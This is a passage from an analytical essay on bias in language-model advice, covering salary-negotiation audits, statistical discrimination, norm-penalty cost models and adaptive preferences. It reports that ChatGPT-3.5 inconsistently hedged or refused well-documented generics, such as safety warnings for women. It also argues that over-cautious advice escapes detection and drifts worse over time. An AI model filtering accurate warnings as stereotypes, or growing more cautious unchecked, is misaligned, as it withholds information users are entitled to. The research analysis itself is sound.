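Models do not disadvantage women in every task. Sorokovikova and colleagues also told models to answer exam questions while playing people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types. Five of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the models marked a user's answers instead, all the significant differences favoured women, whose answers the models accepted as correct more often than men's. Some of the accepted answers were wrong, which may not help someone who is trying to learn.

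*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found that whether a model's career essays treated men and women differently depended on its instructions. Under a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5 per cent of the essays about women recommended stereotypically female occupations. Under a neutral prompt, the model barely distinguished between the sexes and wrote about both in terms more typical of men. A company that deploys a chatbot could therefore create a gap, or remove most of one, without retraining the model.

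In hiring tests, models often favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test of ten models, seven of which were biased against male candidates in at least one industry. It suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports bias in both directions, which a test of hiring decisions alone could miss. Models rated women as more qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man.

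*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports the clearest reversal on salaries. Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones. The study added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the models' answers to people of different backgrounds.

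This method is closer to ordinary use than a prompt that begins "I am a female". But people of different backgrounds may talk to chatbots about different things, so a model could be reacting to the topic of the earlier conversation as well as to how the person writes. Kearney and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' recommendations of universities and places to live did not differ significantly between two dialects of American English.

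Together, the audits support the claim that models hold women back in job negotiations, where Born and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in four models from four companies. They don't support a general claim that models hold women back. The gap for non-White users appears in the salary tests of both Sorokovikova and colleagues and Kearney and colleagues, although their methods were very different.

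### Could the advice simply be accurate?

Born and colleagues consider it statistical discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences, whether or not the average is correct. They discuss and reject the defence that the models are predicting what people want. According to that defence, if women on average care more about flexible hours and men more about pay, a model that knows only a user's gender will be right more often if it takes gender into account.

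The defence has some merit. Suppose a model advises equal numbers of women and men, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men would put flexibility ahead of pay (invented figures). If the model tells everyone to put pay first, it is wrong for half of them. If it recommends flexibility to women and pay to men, it is wrong for only 40 per cent. The second policy is still more accurate if we call it discrimination, and economists use that term to describe a practice without settling whether it is wrong.

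But the model could also ask the user whether pay or flexibility matters more to her, which would bring the errors close to zero, provided that people know the answer. In the usual examples of statistical discrimination, an employer may rely on group averages because it cannot easily learn how productive an applicant will be, and the applicant has reasons to exaggerate. A woman asking a chatbot for advice has every reason to say what she wants, so there is little excuse for relying on a group average when one question can replace it.

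The errors also fall on the people whose wishes depart from traditional roles. In the example, the advice pushes all of the 40 per cent of women who want more pay towards flexibility, and all of the 40 per cent of men who want flexibility towards pay. These people most need advice that doesn't presume those roles.

Born and colleagues add that the averages depend on circumstances. A woman may value flexible hours because she expects to do most of the childcare, or because she thinks her employer would not promote her anyway. They cite research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly job terms shrank once people saw what those terms would cost them in long-term pay. A model trained on choices made under these conditions may help preserve those conditions, and small effects could add up across many users.

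The models may also be inaccurate. Claude's salary gap was ten times Llama's for the same candidates, so the two cannot both be good estimates of the same average. Kearney and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared GPT-4's stories about Indian birth rituals with census figures and found that the stories often over-represented General castes relative to their share of the population. A model's default assumptions may simply reflect who appears most often in its training data.

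Another defence of suggesting lower salaries to women appeals to constraints instead of preferences. It holds that employers would punish a woman for asking for more. If so, a lower target might be prudent, and a model that weighs social penalties would recommend it. But a dollar figure alone doesn't show whether the model weighed a penalty, copied a stereotype or repeated a pattern in its data. It also doesn't help the woman judge for herself. She might have another offer and be happy to take the risk, but she can't make that choice if the model lowers her target without mentioning the risk.

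Asking models to explain their figures would not fully settle why the figures differ, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. A better test would be to state in some prompts that the employer has a fixed pay scale and welcomes negotiation. If the model had been allowing for a penalty for negotiating, the gap should close in those prompts. Born and colleagues did not run such a test and say that their design cannot identify where the differences come from.

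### What a system misses if it ignores identity

An obvious remedy is to forbid a system to use gender, caste, religion or nationality at all, which would work well for some questions. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that the symptoms in their medical questions called for the same decision whatever the patient's background, so any difference between groups was unwarranted. They counted a model as biased if its answers differed by identity, without checking whether the answers were correct.

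That standard fails when identity changes the danger a person faces. The woman in Karnataka is at risk because her colleague is Dalit and her family is not. A system that ignored caste would give her the same reply it gives a woman whose fiancé belongs to her own caste, and an audit that rewarded identical replies would pass it. ChatGPT made much the same mistake when it gave the Afghan boy a reply that would have suited a boy in many other countries.

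The ban would also fail in less dramatic cases. A refugee might need to know that an employer will ask about her work permit, so a system should be able to mention permits without suggesting that she request a lower salary. The audits described here rarely test whether a system gives such warnings, because their designers choose questions in which identity should make no difference. They can catch a system that makes unwarranted distinctions, but not one that never warns anyone.

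### A trait or a condition?

The refugee's permit and her lower salary involve different kinds of claims by the system about her. "Women prefer flexible jobs" attributes a trait to women, which leads an adviser to assume what a particular woman wants. "Some employers penalise women who push for higher pay", if true, describes how other people treat women. An adviser can use it to tell her what may happen to her without assuming what she wants.

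Reported conditions and stereotypes also affect different parts of the cost model. In the earlier example, where breaking a norm was worth 10 and the sanction subtracted 40, a reported condition changes the sanction or its probability, while a stereotype changes the 10. Suppose a model assumes that a woman cares little about promotion and values it at only 4. The break-even probability of a sanction falls from 0.25 to 0.1. If the true probability is 0.2, asking for the promotion is worth 2 to her on average, but the model calculates −4 and advises her not to ask. The model considered the option and estimated the penalty correctly, but its advice is still wrong because it underestimated how much she values promotion.

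Chatbots don't always distinguish the two kinds of claim. The philosophical article *How should AI talk about us?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how ChatGPT-3.5 handled generics, which are general statements about a group, such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs". People worry about generics because they can make a social pattern sound like part of a group's nature. Zhu found that ChatGPT inconsistently hedged or refused them, including some that describe well-documented social conditions. One was that "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night", a warning that users would miss if a chatbot filtered it out as a stereotype.

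Zhu presents ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, as a case study and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. The confusion could easily persist in newer models, because the two kinds of claim can be worded identically. Listeners can take "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" to mean that immigrants lack ambition or that employers won't recognise their qualifications. An automatic check that looks for a group's name next to an unflattering fact will treat both meanings alike.

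Zhu compares four ways to improve chatbots' use of generics and concludes that each has significant drawbacks. Zhu suggests allowing generics when the chatbot clarifies, among other things, how far they apply. The sentence about walking at night needs such clarification because it could mean that women are in more danger than men, or that a woman is in more danger alone than in company, and these claims need different evidence. Neither claim establishes that a particular street is dangerous or that a particular woman should stay at home.

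It would also help if chatbots said who imposes a limit. Telling a woman that "women usually focus on flexibility" gives her nothing to check, but if a chatbot says that some managers react badly when women negotiate over pay, she can ask colleagues whether hers does.

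## How well can the penalties for breaking a norm be known?

A woman may know that some managers react badly when women negotiate their pay. To decide whether to negotiate with hers, she also needs to know how likely a bad reaction is and how much it would harm her. A cost model needs the same two estimates. Pay negotiation is a good test of how accurate such estimates can be, because researchers have studied it for decades and can run experiments on it, which they could not do with honour killings.

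### How evaluators react when women ask for more

*Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations* (Bowles, Babcock and Lai, 2007) tested whether people penalise women more than men for negotiating. In the first experiment, 119 North American students played a bank manager hiring a summer intern. They all read the same CV and nearly the same interview notes, which referred to the candidate as either a man or a woman. Half also read that the candidate had asked for more pay and asked about perks such as a gym membership. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to hire the candidate.

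Asking for more money may seem odd before getting an offer, so the second experiment used an internal candidate who had already been offered a management job. The evaluators, 236 adults after exclusions, read a transcript of the interview and rated how willing they were to work with the candidate. In the third experiment, 247 adults watched actors perform the same interview on video.

| Experiment | Candidate | Rating after accepting the offer or not asking | Rating after asking for more | Drop |
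|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: interview notes | Man | 5.94 | 5.26 | 0.68 |
| 1: interview notes | Woman | 6.19 | 4.63 | 1.56 |
| 2: transcript | Man | 3.24 | 3.02 | 0.22 |
| 2: transcript | Woman | 3.94 | 2.80 | 1.14 |
| 3: video, male evaluators | Man | 4.10 | 3.75 | 0.35 |
| 3: video, male evaluators | Woman | 4.85 | 3.43 | 1.42 |
| 3: video, female evaluators | Man | 4.49 | 3.09 | 1.40 |
| 3: video, female evaluators | Woman | 4.53 | 3.68 | 0.85 |

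Asking lowered women's ratings in every experiment. In the second, asking had no significant effect on men's ratings, and women's ratings fell as much when they asked simply as when they asked assertively. The results are less consistent about who penalises candidates for asking. Male and female evaluators behaved alike in the first two experiments, but in the third, male evaluators penalised only women, while female evaluators penalised both sexes about equally.

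A woman deciding whether to ask needs to compare the rating she would get if she asked with the one she would get if she didn't. In the second experiment, asking lowered women's ratings by 1.14 points. Someone auditing the company for equal treatment might instead compare women who asked (2.80) with men who asked (3.02) and conclude that little was wrong. Asking lowered women's ratings more than men's because women who didn't ask were rated higher than men who didn't.

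These ratings are good evidence that a penalty existed, but they don't provide the numbers needed to model how severe it would be. An average drop of 1.14 could mean that everyone was slightly annoyed or that a few evaluators would have refused to work with her, and these possibilities call for different advice. The evaluators were also judging a stranger with nothing at stake, whereas a manager who has spent weeks filling a post may put up with a request for more money. No experiment in the series measured what the candidate stood to gain. Bowles and colleagues cite an earlier study in which graduates who negotiated got 7.4 per cent more on average than their first offer, but there is no way to convert points on a rating scale into percentages of salary.

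In the fourth experiment, 341 adults played the candidate and chose whether to accept the offer or ask for more. Most leaned towards accepting. When the manager was a man, women were less inclined than men to ask, and their greater nervousness statistically accounted for the difference. But women were not significantly more likely than men to predict that the manager would turn against them. An AI adviser that asked only how likely a penalty was would have received much the same answer from both sexes, and might have learned more by asking how they felt about making the request.

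### When women have to negotiate every time

If women were too timid about negotiating, they would gain by doing it more often. *Knowing When to Ask* (Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund, 2018) tested this with 292 students at Stanford University, half of whom played workers and half firms. Each worker brought a known sum to a joint pot and received a suggested wage a few dollars above or below it. A worker who contributed $15, for instance, might get a suggested wage of $13. In one condition, she could take the $13 or spend three minutes bargaining with the firm by anonymous chat. If they failed to agree, each lost $5, which left her with $8. In the other condition, she had to bargain every time.

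When women could choose whether to bargain, they seem to have skipped mostly negotiations in which they would have lost money, though their results in the ones they entered didn't show this. They bargained 66 per cent of the time, coming out ahead in 74 per cent of those negotiations and losing money in 13 per cent. When women had to bargain every time, they gained no more often, but they lost money in 33 per cent of all rounds, up from 9 per cent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, that rise of 24 points came from the 34 per cent of rounds that women would have skipped, so they would have lost money in roughly 70 per cent of those.

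Men's losses also rose when they had to bargain, from 14 to 25 per cent of rounds. When Exley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 398 people at the University of Pittsburgh, forced bargaining again brought women more losses and no more gains, and this time clearly lowered their average earnings.

A system that learned from the women who chose to bargain would estimate a 13 per cent risk of loss and might recommend bargaining to everyone. The same mistake is easy to make with other norms. People who come out to their families, or marry across caste, may do so partly because they have reason to think it will go well. Their experiences would then understate the danger to those who have not done so.

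Outsiders seem to make this mistake readily. Exley and colleagues asked 399 people online whether women, or in another version men, should negotiate their salaries more often. Of those asked about women, 94 per cent said yes, compared with about 70 per cent of those asked about men. Participants could then give up 25 cents of a 50-cent bonus to take away a future worker's right to decline a negotiation. About 55 per cent paid to do this to a woman and 32 per cent to a man, although they didn't know what wage the worker would be turning down. A chatbot that urges every woman to negotiate similarly has less information than the woman, who can see the offer and often knows the manager.

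Exley and colleagues kept the bargaining anonymous to limit backlash, so their experiment did not test how well women predict it. They also told everyone the size of the penalty for failing to agree, so the women had to judge only how the other side would bargain. In a real job negotiation, a woman may not know what she is worth to the firm, what it can pay or how her manager will treat her afterwards, so she might choose less well than the students did.

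### Does the older picture still hold?

Much of the advice to women about negotiating goes back to a study of new MBA graduates. In that study, 57 per cent of the men but only 7 per cent of the women negotiated the pay for their first job, according to a research review by Recalde and Vesterlund. Linda Babcock and Sara Laschever made the result famous in their 2003 book *Women Don't Ask*.

By contrast, *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024) reports that among 990 people who graduated from a leading American business school between 2015 and 2019, 54 per cent of the women and 44 per cent of the men said in an exit survey that they had negotiated their job offer. Kray and colleagues also asked 296 American adults to guess these results, with a bonus for accuracy. The average guess was 47 per cent for women and 64 per cent for men, so on average people wrongly believed that men negotiated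 more.

The gender difference in how often people negotiate their salaries seems to have changed gradually. Kray and colleagues reanalysed nine studies published between 1982 and 2015 and added their own data. Men reported negotiating more often than women in the early studies, but the difference may have disappeared around 1994 and reversed from about 2007.

None of this shows that the penalty has gone. Women may negotiate more because managers now mind less, because the rewards have grown or because they have decided to put up with the reaction. In a survey of 1,939 of the school's alumni, women were more likely than men to report an unsuccessful attempt to negotiate better pay with their current employer. Women also earned about 22 per cent less, and adjusting for who had asked did not shrink the gap. These refusals were not necessarily sanctions, because a woman who is turned down but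 keeps her manager's goodwill has lost little by asking. The survey did not record whether managers held the requests against the women who made them. Only 22 per cent of the alumni replied, and graduates of a top business school are not typical employees.

Women may also negotiate as often as men and still ask for less. In Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh (2025), *Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men Do*, workers and employers negotiated pay for a laboratory job. Women asked for less and accommodated the other side more, which made agreement more likely but left them with lower salaries. Kray and colleagues found no significant difference between what men and women asked for when 445 MBA students did a negotiating exercise. The average request was $118,673 for women and $116,052 for men. Training may explain the contrast between the studies, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

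In *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026) closely repeated an influential 2010 experiment and found that women still expected negative evaluations more readily than men and asked for lower salaries as a result. Unlike in the original, it made no difference whether people negotiated for themselves or for a friend. The difference in expectations also conflicts with the fourth experiment by Bowles and colleagues, in which women felt more nervous but did not expect significantly more backlash. Finding out whether the women's expectation is still correct would require testing present-day evaluators.

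Even a current average penalty for women could be wrong for a particular woman. PsyPost's *Lower class employees face greater professional backlash for negotiating their salaries* describes research in which human resources professionals saw someone making the same request as less cooperative, and were less inclined to hire them, when that person had a lower-class background. An estimate of the penalty based on MBA graduates might therefore be too low for a cleaner's daughter in her first office job.

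### Saudi men who misjudged their neighbours

People can also misjudge a norm among neighbours they have known for years. In early 2018, only 4 per cent of young married men in a national Saudi survey had a wife working outside the home. Husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29 men in his group.

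In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low. Because the anonymous answers could have been insincere, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a second survey of about 1,500 men across the country. When asked directly, 82 per cent agreed. Some men were instead given a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, which concealed each man's view on women's work. The estimate from these lists was 80 per cent. In this national sample, 92 per cent of men underestimated the support.

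In Riyadh, the researchers told a random half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who were not told, 23 per cent chose the app, and the information raised that share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had not been given the information, 6 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1 per cent said their wives had had an interview. Among the informed men, the figures were 16 and 6 per cent. More of the informed men's wives were also employed outside the home, but the study was too small to establish whether the information had caused this difference.

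Husbands might exaggerate on the telephone to please a researcher, so a further experiment with a Saudi survey company is useful because it relied partly on the company's records. The company offered about 300 women a day's work, either making calls from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Some first heard that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Among women who did not hear this, 18 per cent chose the malls and 15 per cent turned up. Hearing it raised the share who chose the malls by 15 percentage points and the share who turned up by 11.

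Bursztyn and colleagues think silence helps explain the mistaken beliefs. In another national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. On average, these men had very large misperceptions, while men who often discussed it had very small ones. A man who has never heard his neighbours defend working wives may conclude that they object.

The result doesn't necessarily carry over to a closely related norm. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports on a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's employment. But three questions about the effect of women's work on the family produced markedly different patterns. A system given only the figure for women's employment in general could mislead a mother of small children.

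Knowing how many people approve of an act is also not enough to tell how dangerous it is. Suppose that five relatives could each make trouble for a woman who takes a job, and that each has a 13 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent. One objector may not matter if the penalty is gossip, but may be enough if it is violence. Similarly, a survey showing that most people in Karnataka accepted marriages across caste would be encouraging, but it would be little help in predicting how a particular woman's brothers would react to one.

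### What a language model can learn from text

A language model learns about norms mostly from what people write, and people who hide their opinions from neighbours may also avoid writing about them. Suppose that 87 of 100 men support women working and 13 oppose it, but only 5 per cent of the supporters write about it, compared with 60 per cent of the opponents (both rates are invented). About four supporters and eight opponents would then write something, so only 36 per cent of the writers would be in favour. A model trained on their posts could describe the written debate accurately and still be badly wrong about what the population thinks. More posts from the same kinds of men would not help, because supporters would still be underrepresented.

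A model's training data may also include the surveys. The Saudi results are public, so a model trained on them could answer this question more accurately than most of the men could in 2018. It would not have this advantage with norms that nobody has surveyed, which are often the ones people find dangerous to discuss.

Published research can also keep an old estimate in circulation. By May 2023, Google Scholar listed 2,109 citations of *Women Don't Ask*. A model that gives weight to frequently repeated claims could easily predict that women negotiate less often than men, as the people who guessed at Kray and colleagues' results did. It might then overestimate how unusual, and so how risky, it is for a woman to ask for more pay.

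The bias could also lead a model to overestimate or underestimate the danger, depending on the source. Newspapers report a couple's murder but seldom report that a couple married across caste and nothing happened, so a model that relied on news might overestimate the danger. A forum where people share happy coming-out stories could make the danger seem too low. ChatGPT's reply to the Afghan boy shows that a model can also leave out a severe, publicly documented penalty.

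To test a model's knowledge of a norm, a researcher would need to check three forecasts separately: how many people privately support the norm, how many people they think support it, and how many would punish someone for breaking it. Bursztyn and colleagues measured the first two for women's work, so their method would be a good basis for the test if the researcher used new surveys that the model could not have read. The third is harder to measure, because people may not admit that they would punish a relative, or may not know until a relative breaks the norm.

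Prompts often combine these forecasts. GPT-5-nano rated the social acceptance of a Dalit man at 4.11 out of 10 for a Brahmin woman, but the score could have referred to what her relatives thought privately or to what they would say in front of one another. If those differ as much as they did in Riyadh, the score could be accurate for only one of them. An average over many users could also hide serious errors about those who face the harshest penalties, so testers should report results by class, caste and region as well as by country.

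### What estimation errors cost

In the earlier example, breaking a norm is worth 10 − 40p, where p is the probability of the sanction, and the break-even point is 0.25. If p is really 0.2 and the system estimates 0.3, it advises her to comply and she forgoes 2 on average. If p is really 0.3 and the system estimates 0.2, it advises her to break the norm and she loses 2 on average. Errors near the break-even point are easy to make but do little harm. An estimate of p that is off by 0.1 can never leave her worse off by more than 40 × 0.1 = 4 on average, because it changes the advice only if the true value is within 0.1 of the break-even point.

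This reassurance does not hold when the penalty is severe. If the sanction subtracts 4,000 instead of 40, the break-even probability falls to 10/4,000, or 0.25 per cent. Suppose the true probability is 1.25 per cent and the system estimates it at 0.2 per cent. The system will advise her to go ahead, and she will lose 40 on average. If it overestimates the danger instead, she still forgoes at most 10. A more severe penalty therefore increases the potential loss from recklessness but not from excessive caution, at least in a model that counts only the effects on her.

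Severe penalties also require much better evidence. If the probability of the sanction were 25 per cent, the break-even point in the original example, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance that 11 people in a row would escape it. Eleven safe cases are therefore fairly good evidence that the probability is lower. For a break-even point of 0.25 per cent, it would take about 1,200 safe cases in a row, all from families much like hers. Vincent Raj's count of 65 honour killings in Tamil Nadu can't provide that evidence because it doesn't include the number of couples who married across caste and lived.

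When a sanction is reversible, a person can sometimes learn about it by trying. A woman who is unsure of her manager can ask for a small favour before she asks for a raise, and if he sulks, she has learned something and lost little. The woman in Karnataka can't test her brothers like this, so information is worth most to her before she acts. Suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, so without more information she would do better to comply and get 0. Asking a cousin which figure is right would help her only if the cousin didn't tell the brothers. If the cousin was discreet and asking reduced her payoff by 1, she would go ahead half the time for 6 and comply the other half for 0, which averages 2 after subtracting the 1.

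Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A job offer may expire, a fiancé may give up, or a family may use the time to arrange another marriage. A system that assumes delay does no harm will overestimate the value of caution.

Excessive caution is also harder to detect than recklessness. If reckless advice leads to harm, a relative, a court or a journalist might trace the harm back to the advice. But when a woman gives up a marriage that would have been safe, nothing happens that could reveal the mistake. A developer who adjusted the system only after reported harm would therefore make it more cautious each time.

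## Can a system tell acceptance of a norm from fear of the penalty?

A cost model needs an accurate estimate of the penalty, and also of what breaking the norm is worth to a person before any penalty, which is 10 in the running example. A system usually learns that value from what she does or says, and the penalty affects both.

Suppose a woman who uses a job app never applies for evening shifts. She may believe that a mother should be at home in the evening. She may want the extra pay but know that her in-laws would punish her for working then. Or she may scroll past evening shifts because she thinks of them as men's work, without ever having asked herself whether she wants one. The app records the same behaviour in all three cases.

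### What her behaviour reveals

Systems that learn preferences from behaviour commonly assume that people usually, but not always, choose the option that is better for them. If applying in a given week is worth v to the woman and not applying is worth 0, the probability that she applies is

e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + 1)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With β = 0.2, she applies in 88 per cent of weeks if v is 10 and in 12 per cent if v is −10.

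Suppose the first two explanations each start with a probability of 50 per cent. Before any penalty, applying is worth −10 to her if she dislikes evening work and 10 if she likes it. Her in-laws are certain to find out, and their reaction subtracts 40, so the total value of applying is −50 or −30. Either way, she would apply in at most about one week in 400. A year without an application therefore raises the probability that she dislikes the work only from 50 to 53 per cent.

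A norm-blind system leaves out the in-laws, so it predicts that a woman who likes evening work will apply in 88 per cent of weeks. After one week without an application, it puts the probability that she dislikes the work at 88 per cent, and after three weeks at 99.8 per cent. It would reach the same probabilities for a woman who badly wanted the job but did not apply, and more data of the same kind would make the error worse.

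A system can learn least about people's wishes from their behaviour when the penalties are harshest. Under a milder penalty, a woman who liked the work would sometimes take the risk, and the system could learn from her choice.

To tell the explanations apart, the system needs data on what she does when there is no penalty, perhaps from a month in another city. The table shows how likely she is to apply in a given week under each explanation.

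| Explanation | Penalty certain | No penalty | No penalty, and someone suggests evening work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes evening work | Almost 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Likes it but fears the penalty | 0.2% | 88% | 88% |
| Would like it but has never considered it | 0% | 0% | 88% |

If she applies during her first week away, the probability that she likes the work rises from 50 to 88 per cent, again comparing only the first two explanations. If she doesn't apply, she may dislike the work or may never have considered it, and the system could find out which only by suggesting it to her.

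In practice, moving may reduce the danger without removing it. If it cut the risk of punishment to 25 per cent, an application would be even stronger evidence that she liked the work (97 per cent), since she would be unlikely to run that risk for a job she disliked. But if she didn't apply, there would still be a one in three chance that she wanted the job. The app can't create the test by telling her she is safe when she isn't. It has to wait for her circumstances to change, and a month in another city changes other things too, such as who looks after her children.

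### When the system misjudges what was open to her

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, analyse a closely related error. Their term "choice set" means the options a person actually chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

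Fear can remove an option from a person's choice set as effectively as inattention can. If a system wrongly treats an option as available, it will infer that a person who didn't choose it dislikes it.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error on simulated people and robots. Each person chose a route across a grid containing patches of lava, and the robot inferred from the route what the person cared about. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot served the person's true goals than it would have with the correct choice set. In two versions, the robot treated the best route as open to the person when it wasn't.

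When the robot's list contained all the person's real options plus some imaginary ones, the average regret was 0.23. When the list also left out some of the real options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In one example, a person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several better ones that didn't exist, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava.

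A system could easily make the same mistake about a woman who stays with a violent husband. Suppose her only alternative is to return to brothers who would treat her worse. A system that doesn't know about the brothers, and assumes she could rent a flat, would conclude that she prefers the marriage to every alternative. To get this right, it has to know what she avoids by staying and which options she doesn't have.

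These were toy experiments, with 24 runs for each version of the error. The median regret was zero in every version, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. Freedman and colleagues also generated most of the choice sets at random, whereas the restrictions that families and employers impose are not random.

They suggest that it may be safer for a robot to err towards assuming that people have many options, because this makes the most harmful version less likely. That advice needs care where norms are concerned, because a longer list of options is more likely to include the brothers, but also a flat that no landlord would rent to her.

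A system can also detect one of these mistakes more easily than the other. If its model rules out marriage across caste, a single such marriage contradicts the model, and designers can have the system fall back on a safe policy when that happens. But no observation exposes the mistake of assuming that everyone is free to marry across caste when nobody does, because universal dislike of such marriages would explain the record equally well.

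Freedman and colleagues distinguish the options a robot attributes to a person from the actions the robot itself can take. A similar distinction helps with norms. When a job app interprets a woman's past choices, it should treat evening shifts as closed, or nearly closed, to her in the years when her in-laws would have punished her for working them. It can still offer her evening shifts now. The app can treat the norm as a hard constraint on her past choices while treating punishment as a risk she can weigh in future ones, and doing both keeps it from recording her fear as a dislike of evening work.

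### Asking her

The penalty may also affect her answer if the app asks whether she wants evening work. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". When many people do this, it can lead to pluralistic ignorance of the kind found in Riyadh.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to accept the norm or to comply from fear. A woman who accepts it always says she doesn't want evening work. One who is afraid says the same 80 per cent of the time if someone might read her answer, and 20 per cent if she is sure nobody will (both rates are invented). That answer raises the probability that she accepts the norm from 50 to only 56 per cent without privacy, but to 83 per cent with it.

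So a chatbot could learn more than a relative or a survey interviewer, but only if she trusts it, and sharing a phone with her husband would remove most of that advantage. If the chatbot asks "Do you want to work evenings?", she may take the in-laws into account. Adding "if nobody at home minded" limits the question to the 10, but her answer is then a guess about a life she may never have had.

### Preferences that adapt

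A woman may answer truthfully and still want only what the norm allows her. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. A lack of better options has shaped it, so it may not reflect what is good for her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* traces the classic description of adaptive preferences to the philosopher Jon Elster, who used the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. For Elster, the fox's preference changes unconsciously because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, not because the fox has learned anything about grapes.

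The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describe a slower process of habituation over a lifetime. Nussbaum's best-known case is Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Unlike the fox, who decides that the grapes are sour, Vasanti still thought the abuse was painful and bad. But she also thought it was "a part of women's lot in life" and had stopped regarding it as avoidable. If a system asked whether she liked her situation, she would clearly say no, but she might also say no if it asked whether she wanted to leave.

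Adaptation can also occur without threats. The encyclopedia describes a successful 18-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. If the system waited for the penalty to disappear, her behavior would not change, and the system might infer that the beauty norm had not influenced it.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples, from the philosopher Thomas Hill, is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form her own interests and gives any she does form less weight than his, so an assistant that learned her preferences perfectly would mostly learn his.

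### Bargains with a norm

Such cases don't show that a system should discount what oppressed people say they want. One common reason for discounting it is that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, meaning not really the person's own. The philosopher Serene Khader finds deep problems with this view in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (Khader, 2009). In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020), she adds that when oppressed people seem mistaken about what would improve their lives, they are often judging correctly what they would lose through a change, and that outsiders have trouble seeing those losses.

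One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Uma Narayan, is of women who veil at a shrine. The shrine attracts paying visitors partly because the women are visibly pure, and the women live on the income. If someone persuaded them to unveil, they might lose it. A system that classed their veiling as a distorted preference would miss a good economic reason for it.

*Bargaining with Patriarchy*, by the sociologist Kandiyoti (1988), explains how such reasoning can extend over a whole life. She calls the set rules governing relations between men and women a "patriarchal bargain", and women seek as much security as they can get within those rules. In what she calls classic patriarchy, found from North Africa to China, women offer submissiveness and propriety in return for protection. A young bride has to obey her husband's family, including her mother-in-law, and she puts up with it partly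 because she expects to have authority over her own sons' wives one day.

Kandiyoti notes that in Muslim communities under this system, a woman who claimed her inherited share of her father's property would lose the favour of her brothers, who are her only recourse if her husband mistreats or divorces her. A woman who gives up her share may value it highly but want to keep her brothers' support, yet an AI system might infer that she doesn't value it.

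Kandiyoti found much more open resistance where women had other sources of support. In a rice-growing scheme in Gambia, planners gave irrigated land and credit only to men and expected their wives to work on the land. The women had their own swamp rice to grow, so their husbands had to pay them wages or lend them an irrigated plot. The job app needs roughly this comparison, between people who could get by if they refused and people who couldn't. But women in different regions also grew up under different customs, so the comparison can't show that the quieter women privately wanted the same things.

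Kandiyoti also writes that these bargains shape unconscious parts of how women see themselves, and that the prospect of becoming a mother-in-law encourages them to internalise the system thoroughly. A woman may first comply as a calculation about future rewards and later come to believe in the rules.

The reward may also never come. When young men began to earn their own living and choose their own wives, older women lost the authority they had waited for. Kandiyoti cites statistics from China showing that suicide rates were once highest among young women, especially new brides, but rose sharply among women over 45 after the 1930s. One can respect a woman's bargain and still tell her that the other side may be unable to keep it.

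Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two stereotypes of women who follow patriarchal customs. The "prisoner of patriarchy" complies only because others force her, and the "dupe of patriarchy" endorses everything about the custom. The Pirzada women she describes, members of a Sufi Muslim community in India, fit neither stereotype. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion keeps them ignorant of the world. But many would feel uncomfortable without the burqa, and they care about their reputation and their elders' approval. Some also like being able to slip off to the cinema with a friend, knowing their husbands won't recognise them in the street.

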